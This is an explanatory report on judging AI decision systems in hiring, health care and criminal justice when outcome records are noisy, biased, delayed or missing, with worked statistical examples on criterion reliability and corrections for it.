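# Evaluating AI judgment when the outcomes used to check it are unreliable

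## Why outcomes can fail as a test of a decision-maker

Employers, hospitals, courts and child welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. An AI system may rank job applicants, flag suspicious scans, estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial or help a hotline worker decide which reports of abuse need a visit. The natural way to check such a system is to see how its decisions turned out. Weather forecasters can do this easily because they can see the next day whether it rained. The outcomes of decisions about people are usually recorded much less well, which can make a good decision-maker look bad or a bad one look good.

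A hypothetical employer wants to know whether an AI is good at picking workers. The AI scores 1,000 applicants, and the employer hires 200 of them, relying partly on the scores. After a year, a supervisor rates each of the 200, and an analyst finds that the AI's scores correlate .20 with the ratings. The standard deviation of the scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is 10 points among all applicants and 8 among those hired.

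### What a correlation of .20 means

A correlation describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). Suppose four employees have scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90. If their ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. If their ratings are 4, 3, 2 and 5, the top scorer still has the top rating, but the other three are in reverse order and the correlation drops to .20.

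To get that figure, the analyst finds each person's distance from the average score (−15, −5, 5, 15) and from the average rating (0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 1.5), multiplies each person's two distances, and adds the products to get 10. If the same ratings had followed the same order as the scores, the total would have been 50, and 10 divided by 50 is .20.

A correlation of .20 between scores and ratings is weak. If both follow bell curves, about 56 of the 100 higher-scoring recruits will land in the upper half of the ratings, compared with 50 by chance. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only 200 recruits the 95% confidence interval runs from about .06 to .33.

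Hiring researchers call the supervisor's rating the criterion, meaning the outcome measure against which they judge a decision-maker. The AI's score is a predictor, as a test result or an interviewer's mark would be. The correlation between predictor and criterion is the predictor's validity, though computer scientists often use "validity" more broadly, for whether a measure captures the right thing. Criterion reliability is the share of the variation in an outcome measure that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1. Researchers often estimate it by correlating two people's ratings of the same employees, and they call the result interrater reliability.

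A correlation of .20 is ordinary in this field. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century in which tests of general cognitive ability had an average observed validity of .16. So the low number does not by itself show that the AI has poor judgment. It depends both on how well the AI judges applicants and on how well the ratings record what those applicants went on to do. A result of .20 could come from a shrewd AI and very careless supervisors, or from a mediocre AI and careful supervisors.

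### Four faults in the record

The outcomes may contain measurement error, depend on events nobody could foresee, arrive late, or not exist for the people the decision-maker rejected.

In hiring, measurement error is the easiest problem to see, because two supervisors who know the same employee often disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 independent samples and found a correlation of .65 between supervisors' ratings, with .57 for managers and .68 for other staff. On that estimate, about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings does not reflect a view of the employee that a second supervisor would share. An AI that judged applicants' future performance perfectly would still fail to predict that third. Random error of this kind therefore lowers validity. Statisticians call this effect attenuation and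 have formulas to estimate its size.

A measure can also err consistently in one direction, which is worse than random error. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) likens poor reliability to statistical variance, or scatter, and a measure's failure to capture the right thing to statistical bias. In a well-known case, health systems in the United States chose patients for extra care with algorithms that predicted each patient's future costs, as a stand-in for need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one widely used algorithm seemed to work equally well across racial groups when checked against costs. But even exact billing records would have been a poor measure of need, because Black patients faced barriers to care and typically cost less than white patients with similar needs. When researchers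 checked the algorithm against more direct measures of need, they found large disparities.

Even when outcomes are recorded exactly and without bias, they depend partly on chance. Death is about as clear an outcome as medicine has. *Predicting mortality and visualizing health care spending by predicted mortality in Danes* used a machine learning model to estimate the chance that Danes over 65 would die within a year, and found extremely few people with a high predicted risk. Most of the deaths must therefore have been among people to whom the model gave a better than even chance of living. Similarly, if a doctor gives a patient an 80% chance of survival, the patient's death does not show that the doctor misjudged. If the estimate is right, about 20 in 100 such patients will die, so testing it requires the outcomes of the whole group.

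Interviews give some idea of the chance events that affect outcomes. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 40 families from a long-running study. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 items of data collected up to age nine. One girl, Bella, did badly after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy, Charles, attended an online school and mostly did well, but in the term whose grades were being predicted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for him, but he reported 1.75. These events happened after the data collection ended, so no analysis of the data could have found them.

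A reliable outcome can still arrive too late to inform the decision to buy or keep a system. In breast screening, the key outcome is interval cancer, which is cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. The trial also had to be large, because fewer than two in every thousand women had an interval cancer.

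Finally, some outcomes never exist. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges who decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Crime outcomes are visible only for the defendants whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended. Machine learning researchers call such data selective labels. The invented employer has the same gap, since 800 of its 1,000 applicants have no rating. If the AI marks down career changers who would have done well, most of them will be among the 800, and the ratings of the other 200 will show little sign of the mistake.

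Outcome data from child welfare hotlines can be both incomplete and a doubtful measure of risk. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe algorithms that use a child's estimated chance of entering foster care as a proxy for the risk to the child. Some children at risk need another kind of help and never enter care. Investigators' findings also exist only for the calls that hotline workers pass on. If workers always turn down a certain type of call, the data contain no outcomes for that type, and the usual statistical adjustments fail because they rely on observed cases to represent similar unobserved ones.

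### More data of the same kind

What an employer can most easily get is another year of the same records. For most of these problems that is the wrong remedy.

| Fault | What reduces it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the measure | More raters for each employee; a better rating method | More employees with one rating each |
| A measure that leans one way | A different measure | More raters with the same leaning |
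| Chance | More information at the time of the decision; a shorter gap before the outcome | A more exact outcome measure |
| Delay | An early result that tracks the later one | A larger sample with the same follow-up |
| Missing outcomes | Accepting some cases the decision-maker would reject; comparing strict and lenient decision-makers | More cases that passed the same filter |

With 20,000 recruits instead of 200 and the same correlation, the analyst could place it between about .19 and .21. That would show very precisely how the scores relate to one supervisor's opinion of the people who got in. But the correlation would be as attenuated as before, and 80,000 rejected applicants would have no rating.

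Chance is a partial exception because luck tends to even out over many decisions. More cases cannot make a father's death foreseeable, but a large enough sample can show which of two decision-makers is better, even when neither can be very accurate.

Reducing one fault can also worsen another. A later outcome may be closer to what the employer cares about, but a longer wait gives chance events more time to affect it. Sometimes the decision itself changes the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a separate source of bias. For example, a correct warning that a child is at risk may look like a false alarm because a social worker's visit made the child safer.

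### What hiring research offers, and where an AI differs from a test

Hiring is the best-documented case of people trying to judge a selection method by unreliable outcomes. Doubts about supervisors' ratings go back at least to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, which *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* cites alongside much later work with the same complaint. Since then, researchers have repeatedly measured how much raters disagree, developed corrections for that disagreement and for applicants missing from the data, and applied them to most of the tests and interviews employers use. But Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had made a large error for decades by applying one standard correction to studies where it did not belong, which made many selection methods look better than they were. Evaluators of AI who borrow these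 methods could make the same mistake.

The evidence on AI selectors is much thinner. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter or rank candidates, and finds it unclear whether the companies behind the models offer any guarantee of validity that an outsider could verify. Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI recruitment in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. They caution that a better result on a company's past records does not prove better hiring or better job performance. They also do not accept agreement with human recruiters as proof of correctness, because recruiters disagree among themselves and may repeat old inequities.

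An evaluator also cannot treat an AI like a printed test. The questions on a printed test stay the same from year to year, so a validity study from five years ago still applies. Zhao and Wei point out that results for AI agents are less stable than ordinary test scores because models are updated and because web content and the tools an AI can use change. By the time the invented employer has its one-year ratings, the vendor may have replaced the model that produced the scores.

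The AI may also have learned from the same flawed outcomes that the evaluator is using to check it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies two ways developers can carry the bias of past decisions into an algorithm: they train it to predict the human decision itself, or they count everyone the human rejected as a failure. Training on past ratings can cause a similar problem. If supervisors have long underrated part-time workers, an AI trained on their ratings will tend to score similar applicants low. New supervisors with the same prejudice will then rate those recruits low too, which will inflate the AI's measured validity. The standard correction for unreliable ratings inflates it further, because it assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to the AI's scores. Evaluators therefore can't assume that .20 understates how well the AI judges. Some older hiring tools, such as questionnaires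 whose scoring is based on past employees' ratings, have the same weakness.

The third difference is that an AI may know better than the people who grade it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine AI answers to six sets of physics problems. In three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases they audited were faults in the question, the answer key or the grading, and four were the model's mistakes. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote to be hard, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the physicists dropped flawed questions and cut the set from 202 to 116. In these four sets, they also audited only questions on which every attempt by that model had been marked wrong, so they were unlikely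 to find wrong answers that had been marked right. Even so, the original scores badly understated what the model could do.

When an AI rates a recruit highly and the supervisor does not, the employer cannot settle the disagreement by working the problem again, as physicists can. The supervisor's rating may be the only evidence available, in which case the AI is marked wrong even if it detected something the supervisor missed.

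### The order of work

An evaluator with the employer's spreadsheet should choose which outcome to use before adjusting the .20, because no correction for noise can fix a rating that measures the wrong thing. The evaluator should then measure how reliable that outcome is, correct for its unreliability, and finally account for the 800 applicants nobody rated. The history of hiring tests is the best guide to how misleading a mistake in those corrections can be.

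If the outcome will come too late to be useful, the evaluator has to look for earlier evidence. If expert opinion is the only standard available, the evaluator needs to know how often the experts agree with one another. The next step is to estimate how well anyone could have predicted the outcome from the applications, because otherwise a low score for the AI is hard to interpret. Some checks need no outcomes, such as whether the AI gives the same applicant the same score twice. The evaluator can then compare the AI with human recruiters and simple rules on the same cases and against the same criterion, and the employer can decide how much to let the AI do and who should monitor it.

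## Choosing the outcome to judge by

The hypothetical employer checked its AI against supervisors' ratings because it already had them. Convenience is a common but poor reason for choosing an outcome, and the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles* (2003), which condenses professional guidance on validating hiring tests, advises against it. An employer that relies on ratings will keep whichever AI best predicts ratings, even if another would have found better workers.

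### Deficiency and contamination

A criterion can leave out part of what matters, which psychologists call deficiency, or pick up something irrelevant, which they call contamination. Judging call centre staff by calls per hour does both, because the count omits whether the callers' problems were solved and is higher for staff who happen to get easy calls.

*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives an example of contamination that also applies to AI. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions at work. Knowing the score may raise the rating, which would make the test seem to predict performance better than it does. If supervisors at the invented employer can see the AI's scores, some of the .20 may have arisen this way. The employer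 can prevent this by hiding the scores from anyone who rates recruits.

When a criterion is deficient, an AI gets no credit for detecting anything the criterion omits. Contamination can raise or lower measured validity. If supervisors favour confident talkers and the AI ignores confidence, the supervisors' preference adds noise and lowers the correlation. If the AI also favours confident talkers, the correlation rises, even though the shared preference makes neither a better judge of the work.

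### What an employer could measure

| Outcome | What it leaves out | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Work the supervisor doesn't see | Liking, expectations, knowledge of the AI's score |
| Hands-on work test | Effort on an ordinary day; most teamwork | Nerves; practice at the tested task |
| Output count | Quality; help given to colleagues | Shift, equipment, sales territory |
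| Retention | How well the person works | Better offers, family moves, layoffs |
| Agreement with past human decisions | Whatever past recruiters missed | Recruiters' habits and prejudices |

The one real advantage of ratings is that a supervisor can consider the whole job, including parts that nobody counts. But according to SIOP's guide, supervisors' liking for an employee, their expectations and whether the two share an ethnicity all strongly influence ratings. It is also often unclear what a rating of "overall performance" covers. Sackett and colleagues complain that many validity studies report only that performance was a composite of several items, or use a single rating without recording whether raters were meant to consider anything beyond assigned tasks. Two supervisors in the same company could easily interpret such a rating differently.

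Output counts can be much steadier. Sackett and colleagues cite a study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items each processed per minute in one week correlated .80, on average, with their rate in another. Speed is therefore a repeatable measure, but it doesn't show how well a cashier treats customers.

Retention is easy to record and matters a good deal where training is expensive. But a raw count doesn't distinguish someone who left for a better job from someone dismissed for theft. Separating resignations from dismissals would make the measure far more useful.

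No single row of the table covers the whole job, which is a reason to use more than one. SIOP's guide gives similar advice for judging programmes of organisational change. It also warns that a predictor may improve results in one part of an organisation while harming another part.

### The same tests against two criteria

The choice of criterion can change how well a selection method appears to work. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute over tests of general mental ability. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports averages calculated from data that the psychologist John Hunter published in 1983. The average validity of mental ability tests was .49 when measured against hands-on performance tests, in which workers carry out real tasks while someone scores them (11 studies, 3,281 people), and .27 when measured against supervisor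 ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people).

Both averages are corrected for unreliable outcomes, so the gap is hard to explain by supervisors being less consistent than test scorers. If neither outcome contained measurement error, about 66 of 100 people with above-average test scores would be in the upper half on the hands-on tests, compared with 59 on the ratings.

Work simulations and supervisor ratings seem to measure partly different things. Cucina and Hayes report an analysis in which the two correlated only .20. Correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of people studied raised the correlation to .35. If both measured the same underlying quality, the corrected correlation should have been close to 1.

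Data from the US Army's Project A, a large study of how to select soldiers, show an even wider gap. Mental ability predicted a measure built from supervisor and peer ratings at .15 and core technical proficiency at .63. Some of that difference may arise because the technical measure included job knowledge tests, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on another.

Sackett and colleagues had offered an explanation in the article that Cucina and Hayes were criticising. They distinguished maximum performance, what people achieve when they try their hardest, from typical performance, their average over a long period. In the Army's hands-on tests, a soldier might repair a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people will make an effort for a short time while someone watches. Performance in ordinary work also depends on how hard people choose to try, so ability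 should predict it less well.

Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests capture only maximum performance, meaning what people can do at full effort. Participants often hear that the results are for research only, which may make them try less hard. Personality measures also predicted the Army's technical measure better than its ratings measure (correlations of .26 and .18), which would be odd if everyone had been trying their hardest. This evidence is indirect because the technical measure combined hands-on tests with knowledge tests and ratings.

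In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept that ratings may be deficient and that researchers know little about what ratings measure, but note that most of what the field knows about predicting job performance rests on them. They also agree that employers should select for the outcomes they care about. Statistics can't determine which outcomes those should be. A fire service may care most about how its staff perform in an emergency, while a call centre may care about performance in an average week. Sackett and colleagues suggest that selecting for maximum performance makes more sense where training, leadership and culture are strong enough to keep everyday work close to people's best.

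The hypothetical employer therefore can't tell from the AI's correlation of .20 with ratings how well the AI would predict scores on a work test. To find out, the employer would have to give the recruits a work test.

### Errors that follow group membership

Adding raters does not cancel out a prejudice they share, and an AI can learn that prejudice, as with the underrated part-time workers. *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, notes that systematic bias can persist through repeated measurement and inflate validity.

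Biased outcomes also undermine many of the usual fairness checks, which compare an AI's error rates between groups. Suppose an employer has 100 recruits from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each do good work. Supervisors recognise all 50 in group A but only 30 in group B, and rate everyone else as poor. One AI picks exactly the people the supervisors rate as good, so measured against the ratings it makes no errors in either group. A second AI picks the 100 people who do good work. Measured against the same ratings, it makes no errors in group A but appears to make 20 among the 70 people in group B rated as poor. A fairness audit based on these ratings would clear the first AI and flag the second, even though the first misses 20 good workers in group B and the second misses none.

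Something similar happened in the case mentioned earlier, where American health systems used an algorithm's cost predictions to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes how the algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and those from the 55th to the 96th might join if their doctor agreed. Cost was a plausible choice because sicker patients generally cost more.

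Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. Among patients at very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

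The algorithm performed well at the task its developers set. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional check of predictive validity, because cost was a well-measured outcome.

Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care.

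Later research has looked at how to limit the damage when developers have to train on a biased outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it better at predicting the recorded outcome but worse at predicting the real one. Its main example is re-arrest, which courts use as a stand-in for reoffending even though it also depends on where police patrol.

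Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's district and for a tenth in the second's, so the first has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. If each person's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of 12 the next year, the first will commit 8 offences and face 4 arrests, while the second will commit 16 and face 1.6. A model that uses the district will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested again, but a judge who reads that rating as a risk of crime will rank the two in the wrong order. A model that doesn't use the district would at least score them equally.

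For cases like this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule that applies to inputs with a linear effect in the model. The developer should drop such an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the real one, or the reverse. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the real outcome, so the researchers had to simulate who went on to offend after 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. Leaving out location helped under some of their assumptions and hurt under others. If the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by independent random error, extra information generally helps.

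The researchers tested the idea more directly on a privacy-protected version of the health-cost data, which includes measures of illness. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients. An evaluator who judged both models by cost would probably have chosen the larger one. Even the count of diseases is imperfect, since patients with poor access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses.

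A newer method, AEquity, aims to identify a biased outcome from a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a test on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available cost data. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and helped select the least biased of the three. An employer would need records of several outcomes to do the same.

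American hiring rules have long addressed this problem, though their status is now in doubt. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which appear in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) regulations, employers should consider possible bias when they choose criterion measures and should develop supervisor ratings carefully. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, and the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since removed references to them from federal hiring rules. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to propose rescinding the guidelines, though the plan did not itself change the law.

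### Why agreement with recruiters is a weak standard

Vendors can measure agreement with past human decisions without waiting a year for ratings. This measure suits an AI that only has to apply a settled rule, such as checking that a driver has the right licence. But if an AI is meant to choose better than recruiters do, the measure can rank better systems below worse ones.

Suppose a recruiter decides on 100 applicants and gets 70 right. One AI copies every decision, so it is also right 70 times and agrees with the recruiter 100 times. A second AI reverses five of the correct decisions and copies the rest, so it is right 65 times and agrees 95 times. A third keeps the 70 correct decisions and corrects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so it is right 85 times but agrees only 85 times. Ranking the three by agreement with the recruiter would put the most accurate one last.

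Resemblance to past hires has the same weakness. If the company has never hired career changers, an AI that recommends them will look mistaken even if those candidates would have done well. Cases where the AI disagrees with past decisions are still worth investigating. A panel of experts may be a better standard than one recruiter's old decisions, though experts also disagree.

### Questions to settle before looking at the data

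Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing to machine learning. An evaluator states the conclusion that the score is meant to support, lists what must be true for it to follow, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the conclusion to fit. The employer can do the first two steps before anyone opens the spreadsheet, by answering questions such as these:

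- Is the claim that the AI predicts ratings, or that it finds people who do the job well? The second needs evidence that ratings reflect the work.
- Does the employer care about typical or maximum performance, and over what period?
- Which parts of the job would never show up in the chosen outcome?
- What besides good work could raise or lower the outcome, and could the AI detect it from an application?
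- Will the people who record the outcome know the AI's scores?
- Would a better prediction change any decisions? Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of a Wisconsin system for spotting likely school dropouts, which suggested that it had little or no effect on students' success.
- Which result, on which outcome, would count as failure?

The employer should write down a numerical answer to the last question before seeing the results. If the AI's scores were unrelated to five outcomes, and those outcomes were unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one would pass a conventional 5% significance test would be about 23%. An analyst who picks the outcome afterwards can usually find a favorable result to report. The employer might decide in advance that the AI fails if its scores correlate below .10 with a work test given to all 200 recruits, or if high scorers are dismissed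 for misconduct as often as low scorers, even if it predicts the ratings well.

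## Measuring the reliability of the outcome and correcting for it

Suppose the employer decides that supervisors' ratings, despite their faults, are the outcome it wants to predict. It then needs to estimate how much the ratings' unreliability has lowered the AI's correlation of .20. The usual method is a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The correction is a single division, but its result depends on how reliable a supervisor's rating is, and researchers have disagreed about that for decades.

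### Where the correction comes from

Spearman's method treats each rating as a true score plus an error. For supervisors' ratings, an employee's true score is the average that a very large number of similar supervisors would give. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance (squared standard deviation) of the ratings is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. If the ratings have a variance of 1, with 0.60 coming from true scores and 0.40 from errors, criterion reliability is 0.60.

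A correlation is the covariance of two measures, which reflects how far they move together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the AI's scores are unrelated to the errors, the errors add nothing to the covariance. But they do widen the spread of the ratings, whose standard deviation is 1, while that of the true scores is √0.60, or about 0.77. The AI's correlation with the ratings is therefore only 77% of its correlation with the true scores. In general:

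observed validity = validity against true scores × √(criterion reliability)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction:

corrected validity = observed validity ÷ √(criterion reliability)

For the invented employer, the formula gives .20 / .77 = .26. It does not correct for errors in the AI's scores, because the employer has to hire using those scores as they are.

Nobody can observe true scores, but we can estimate the reliability with ratings from a second supervisor. If the two supervisors' errors are unrelated, whatever their ratings have in common comes from the true scores, so the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability. The AI's correlation with the ratings is instead reduced by a factor of the square root of the reliability, because only one of the two variables being correlated contains rating error.

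The most important assumption is that the rating errors are unrelated to the AI's scores. If the AI tends to score people high when supervisors overrate them, the correction will make its validity look too high. The two supervisors' errors must also be unrelated to each other. If both underrate part-time workers, their shared prejudice counts as part of the true score, and the corrected figure measures how well the AI predicts an opinion the supervisors share.

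The correction does not make the evidence stronger. The 95% confidence interval around .20 ran from about .06 to .33. Dividing both ends by .77 widens it to about .08 to .43, even if the employer knows the reliability exactly.

### Why one rating has several reliabilities

Researchers measure the consistency of ratings in three main ways. Internal consistency is how well the items on one supervisor's form agree. Stability is how well one supervisor's ratings of the same people agree at two different times. Interrater reliability is how well two supervisors' ratings of the same people agree. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled studies of all three. The averages for supervisors were .86 for internal consistency, .81 for stability and .52 for interrater reliability, according to *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability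 of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019).

The figures differ because each method counts different things as error. A supervisor who finds a quiet employee irritating may mark that person down on every item, and again six months later. The ratings will be consistent across items and over time, but another supervisor may not share the opinion. Only the comparison between supervisors counts the irritation as error. Correcting with .86 or .81 would raise the AI's correlation from .20 to .22, while correcting with .52 would raise it to .28. Sackett and colleagues recommend interrater reliability because the main source of error in a rating is one person's idiosyncratic view.

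Having the same supervisor fill out a longer form does little to solve the problem. In ratings collected for research, Salgado and Moscoso found average agreement of .61 on forms with several items and .62 on single-item scales. After they corrected for samples that covered only a narrow range of employees, agreement was higher on the longer forms, at .70 compared with .63.

More supervisors help much more reliably. If *k* supervisors are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the reliability of their average rating is:

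*k* × reliability of one ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability of one)

If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of .60, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of .75, and the average of three has a reliability of .82. If the AI's validity against true scores is .26, its expected correlation with the average of two ratings is about .22. An analyst who uses that average must correct with .75, because correcting with .60 would adjust for error that the averaging has already removed.

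For output counts, reliability mainly means consistency over time. One week's count of the supermarket cashiers' speed had a reliability of .80, and Sackett and colleagues report .95 for four weeks combined. Correction would raise a correlation of .20 with one week's speed to .22, and the same correlation with four weeks' speed to .21. But a steady influence, such as always working at the busiest checkout, would count as part of the true score however long the employer kept counting.

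### What studies of supervisors have found

For many years the standard estimate of agreement between raters was .52, which Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt calculated from 40 samples with 14,650 people. Most of those people were in a single study of 79 companies that H. R. Rothstein published in 1990. Salgado and Moscoso point out that the people rated in that study were themselves supervisors. Each was rated by their direct manager and by someone else well placed to judge. Both features may have lowered agreement, because raters seem to agree less about managers than about other staff, and the second rater may have seen less of the person's work.

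Salgado and Moscoso gathered 219 samples of ratings. Agreement averaged .61 in the 201 samples collected for research and .45 in the 18 that employers used for decisions such as pay and promotion. A few very large samples largely determine the .45, and when each sample counts equally, the averages are .64 and .55. Some gap is plausible, because a manager whose rating affects someone's pay may care more about motivating staff or avoiding a quarrel than about accuracy.

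In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier averages were too low because they often compared a direct supervisor with a more senior manager. Only 22 samples met their requirement that both raters directly supervise the employee. Interrater reliability in those samples averaged .65, with .60 for ratings made in ordinary operations and .67 for ratings made for research.

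*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* also reports an average of .65, but it advises against using any single average because agreement varies so much by type of job. It recommends using estimates for the specific job or from the employer's own workforce. It reports .57 for managers and .68 for other staff, using a method that stops large samples from dominating. A 2022 conference paper with the same title, which Sackett and colleagues cite, reported .46 and .61 for these groups.

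| Source | Ratings compared | Reliability | The AI's .20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salgado and Moscoso | Used for decisions such as pay and promotion | .45 | .30 |
| Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt | Overall performance | .52 | .28 |
| *An Updated Meta-Analysis* | Managers | .57 | .26 |
| Speer and colleagues | Two direct supervisors, ordinary operations | .60 | .26 |
| Salgado and Moscoso | Collected for research | .61 | .26 |
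| Speer and colleagues | Two direct supervisors, all purposes | .65 | .25 |
| *An Updated Meta-Analysis* | Staff who are not managers | .68 | .24 |

For this employer, the choice of reliability estimate matters less than the small number of recruits. Corrected validity ranges from .24 to .30 across the table, while sampling error alone could put the uncorrected figure between about .06 and .33. The choice matters more when the observed correlation is larger, since .40 would be corrected to between .49 and .60.

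The employer could avoid borrowing an estimate by asking a second supervisor to rate the same recruits. If the second supervisor rated 50 of them and the two sets of ratings correlated .60, the 95% confidence interval for the reliability would run from .39 to .75, which is wider than the range in the table. With second ratings for all 200, the interval would run from .50 to .68, and the corrected validity would lie between .24 and .28 if the observed validity of .20 were exact. Sackett and colleagues advise using a local estimate if two qualified raters are available, otherwise one from a very similar setting, and failing that, a published average for the relevant kind of job. They suggest averaging equally credible estimates.

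The analyst should correct for the outcome's unreliability before adjusting for the applicants who were turned away, because the estimate of reliability also comes only from people who got the job.

### Why a low reliability estimate is tempting

The less reliable the supervisors' ratings, the more the formula raises the AI's estimated validity. If the reliability estimate is right, this doesn't favor an employer with careless supervisors, because their errors lower the observed correlation and the correction, on average, only offsets that drop. But if the reliability estimate is too low, the correction overstates the AI's validity.

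This can happen when the second rater hardly knows the employee. Suppose two direct supervisors' ratings would correlate at .65, but the employer asks a distant senior manager for the second rating and finds a correlation of only .45. The employer then reports a corrected validity of .30 instead of .25, although the AI hasn't changed. A vendor who wants a good result therefore has a reason to prefer the lowest published reliability estimate. Sackett and colleagues warn that even an analyst trying to be cautious may choose the lower of two estimates, when the higher one is the cautious choice.

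LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) argue in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* that personnel psychology now reports stronger prediction of job performance largely because it has lowered its standards for criterion reliability, rather than because selection methods have improved. Earlier research found that psychologists could account for no more than about 16% of the variation in job performance, equivalent to a correlation of .40. Many later studies credited a single predictor with between 16% and 36%.

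They support this by correcting several predictors at once, which produces totals they find suspect. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Three unrelated tests each correlate .40 with job ratings, so together they account for 48% of the variation in the ratings. If the ratings' reliability is .52, the same tests account for 92% of the variation in true scores, which would leave only 8% for everything else, including effort, luck and the quality of management.

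However, a surprising total does not show which number is wrong. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defend the correction and argue that a low estimate of reliability may be accurate. They also criticise a proposal by Foster and colleagues to assume that only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects the person being rated, and to square the correlation and multiply the result by four. Oh and Le show that this is the same as correcting the correlation with a reliability of .25 and then squaring it.

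At that reliability, the employer's .20 would double to .40, and an observed correlation of .60 would become an impossible 1.20. Any correlation above the square root of the assumed reliability will exceed 1 after correction. If it exceeds 1 by more than sampling error can explain, either the reliability estimate or one of the assumptions is wrong. Oh and Le note that pooled estimates of reliability are mostly between .50 and .60.

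### Whether disagreement between supervisors is error

All these corrections treat the difference between two supervisors' views of an employee as error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argue that supervisors differ in systematic ways, so the differences are not random measurement error. One supervisor may mostly see an employee dealing with clients while another sees the same person organising deliveries. If the employee is good with clients and bad at logistics, the two ratings should differ, and both may be accurate. Murphy and DeShon also describe conditions in which agreement between raters overstates reliability.

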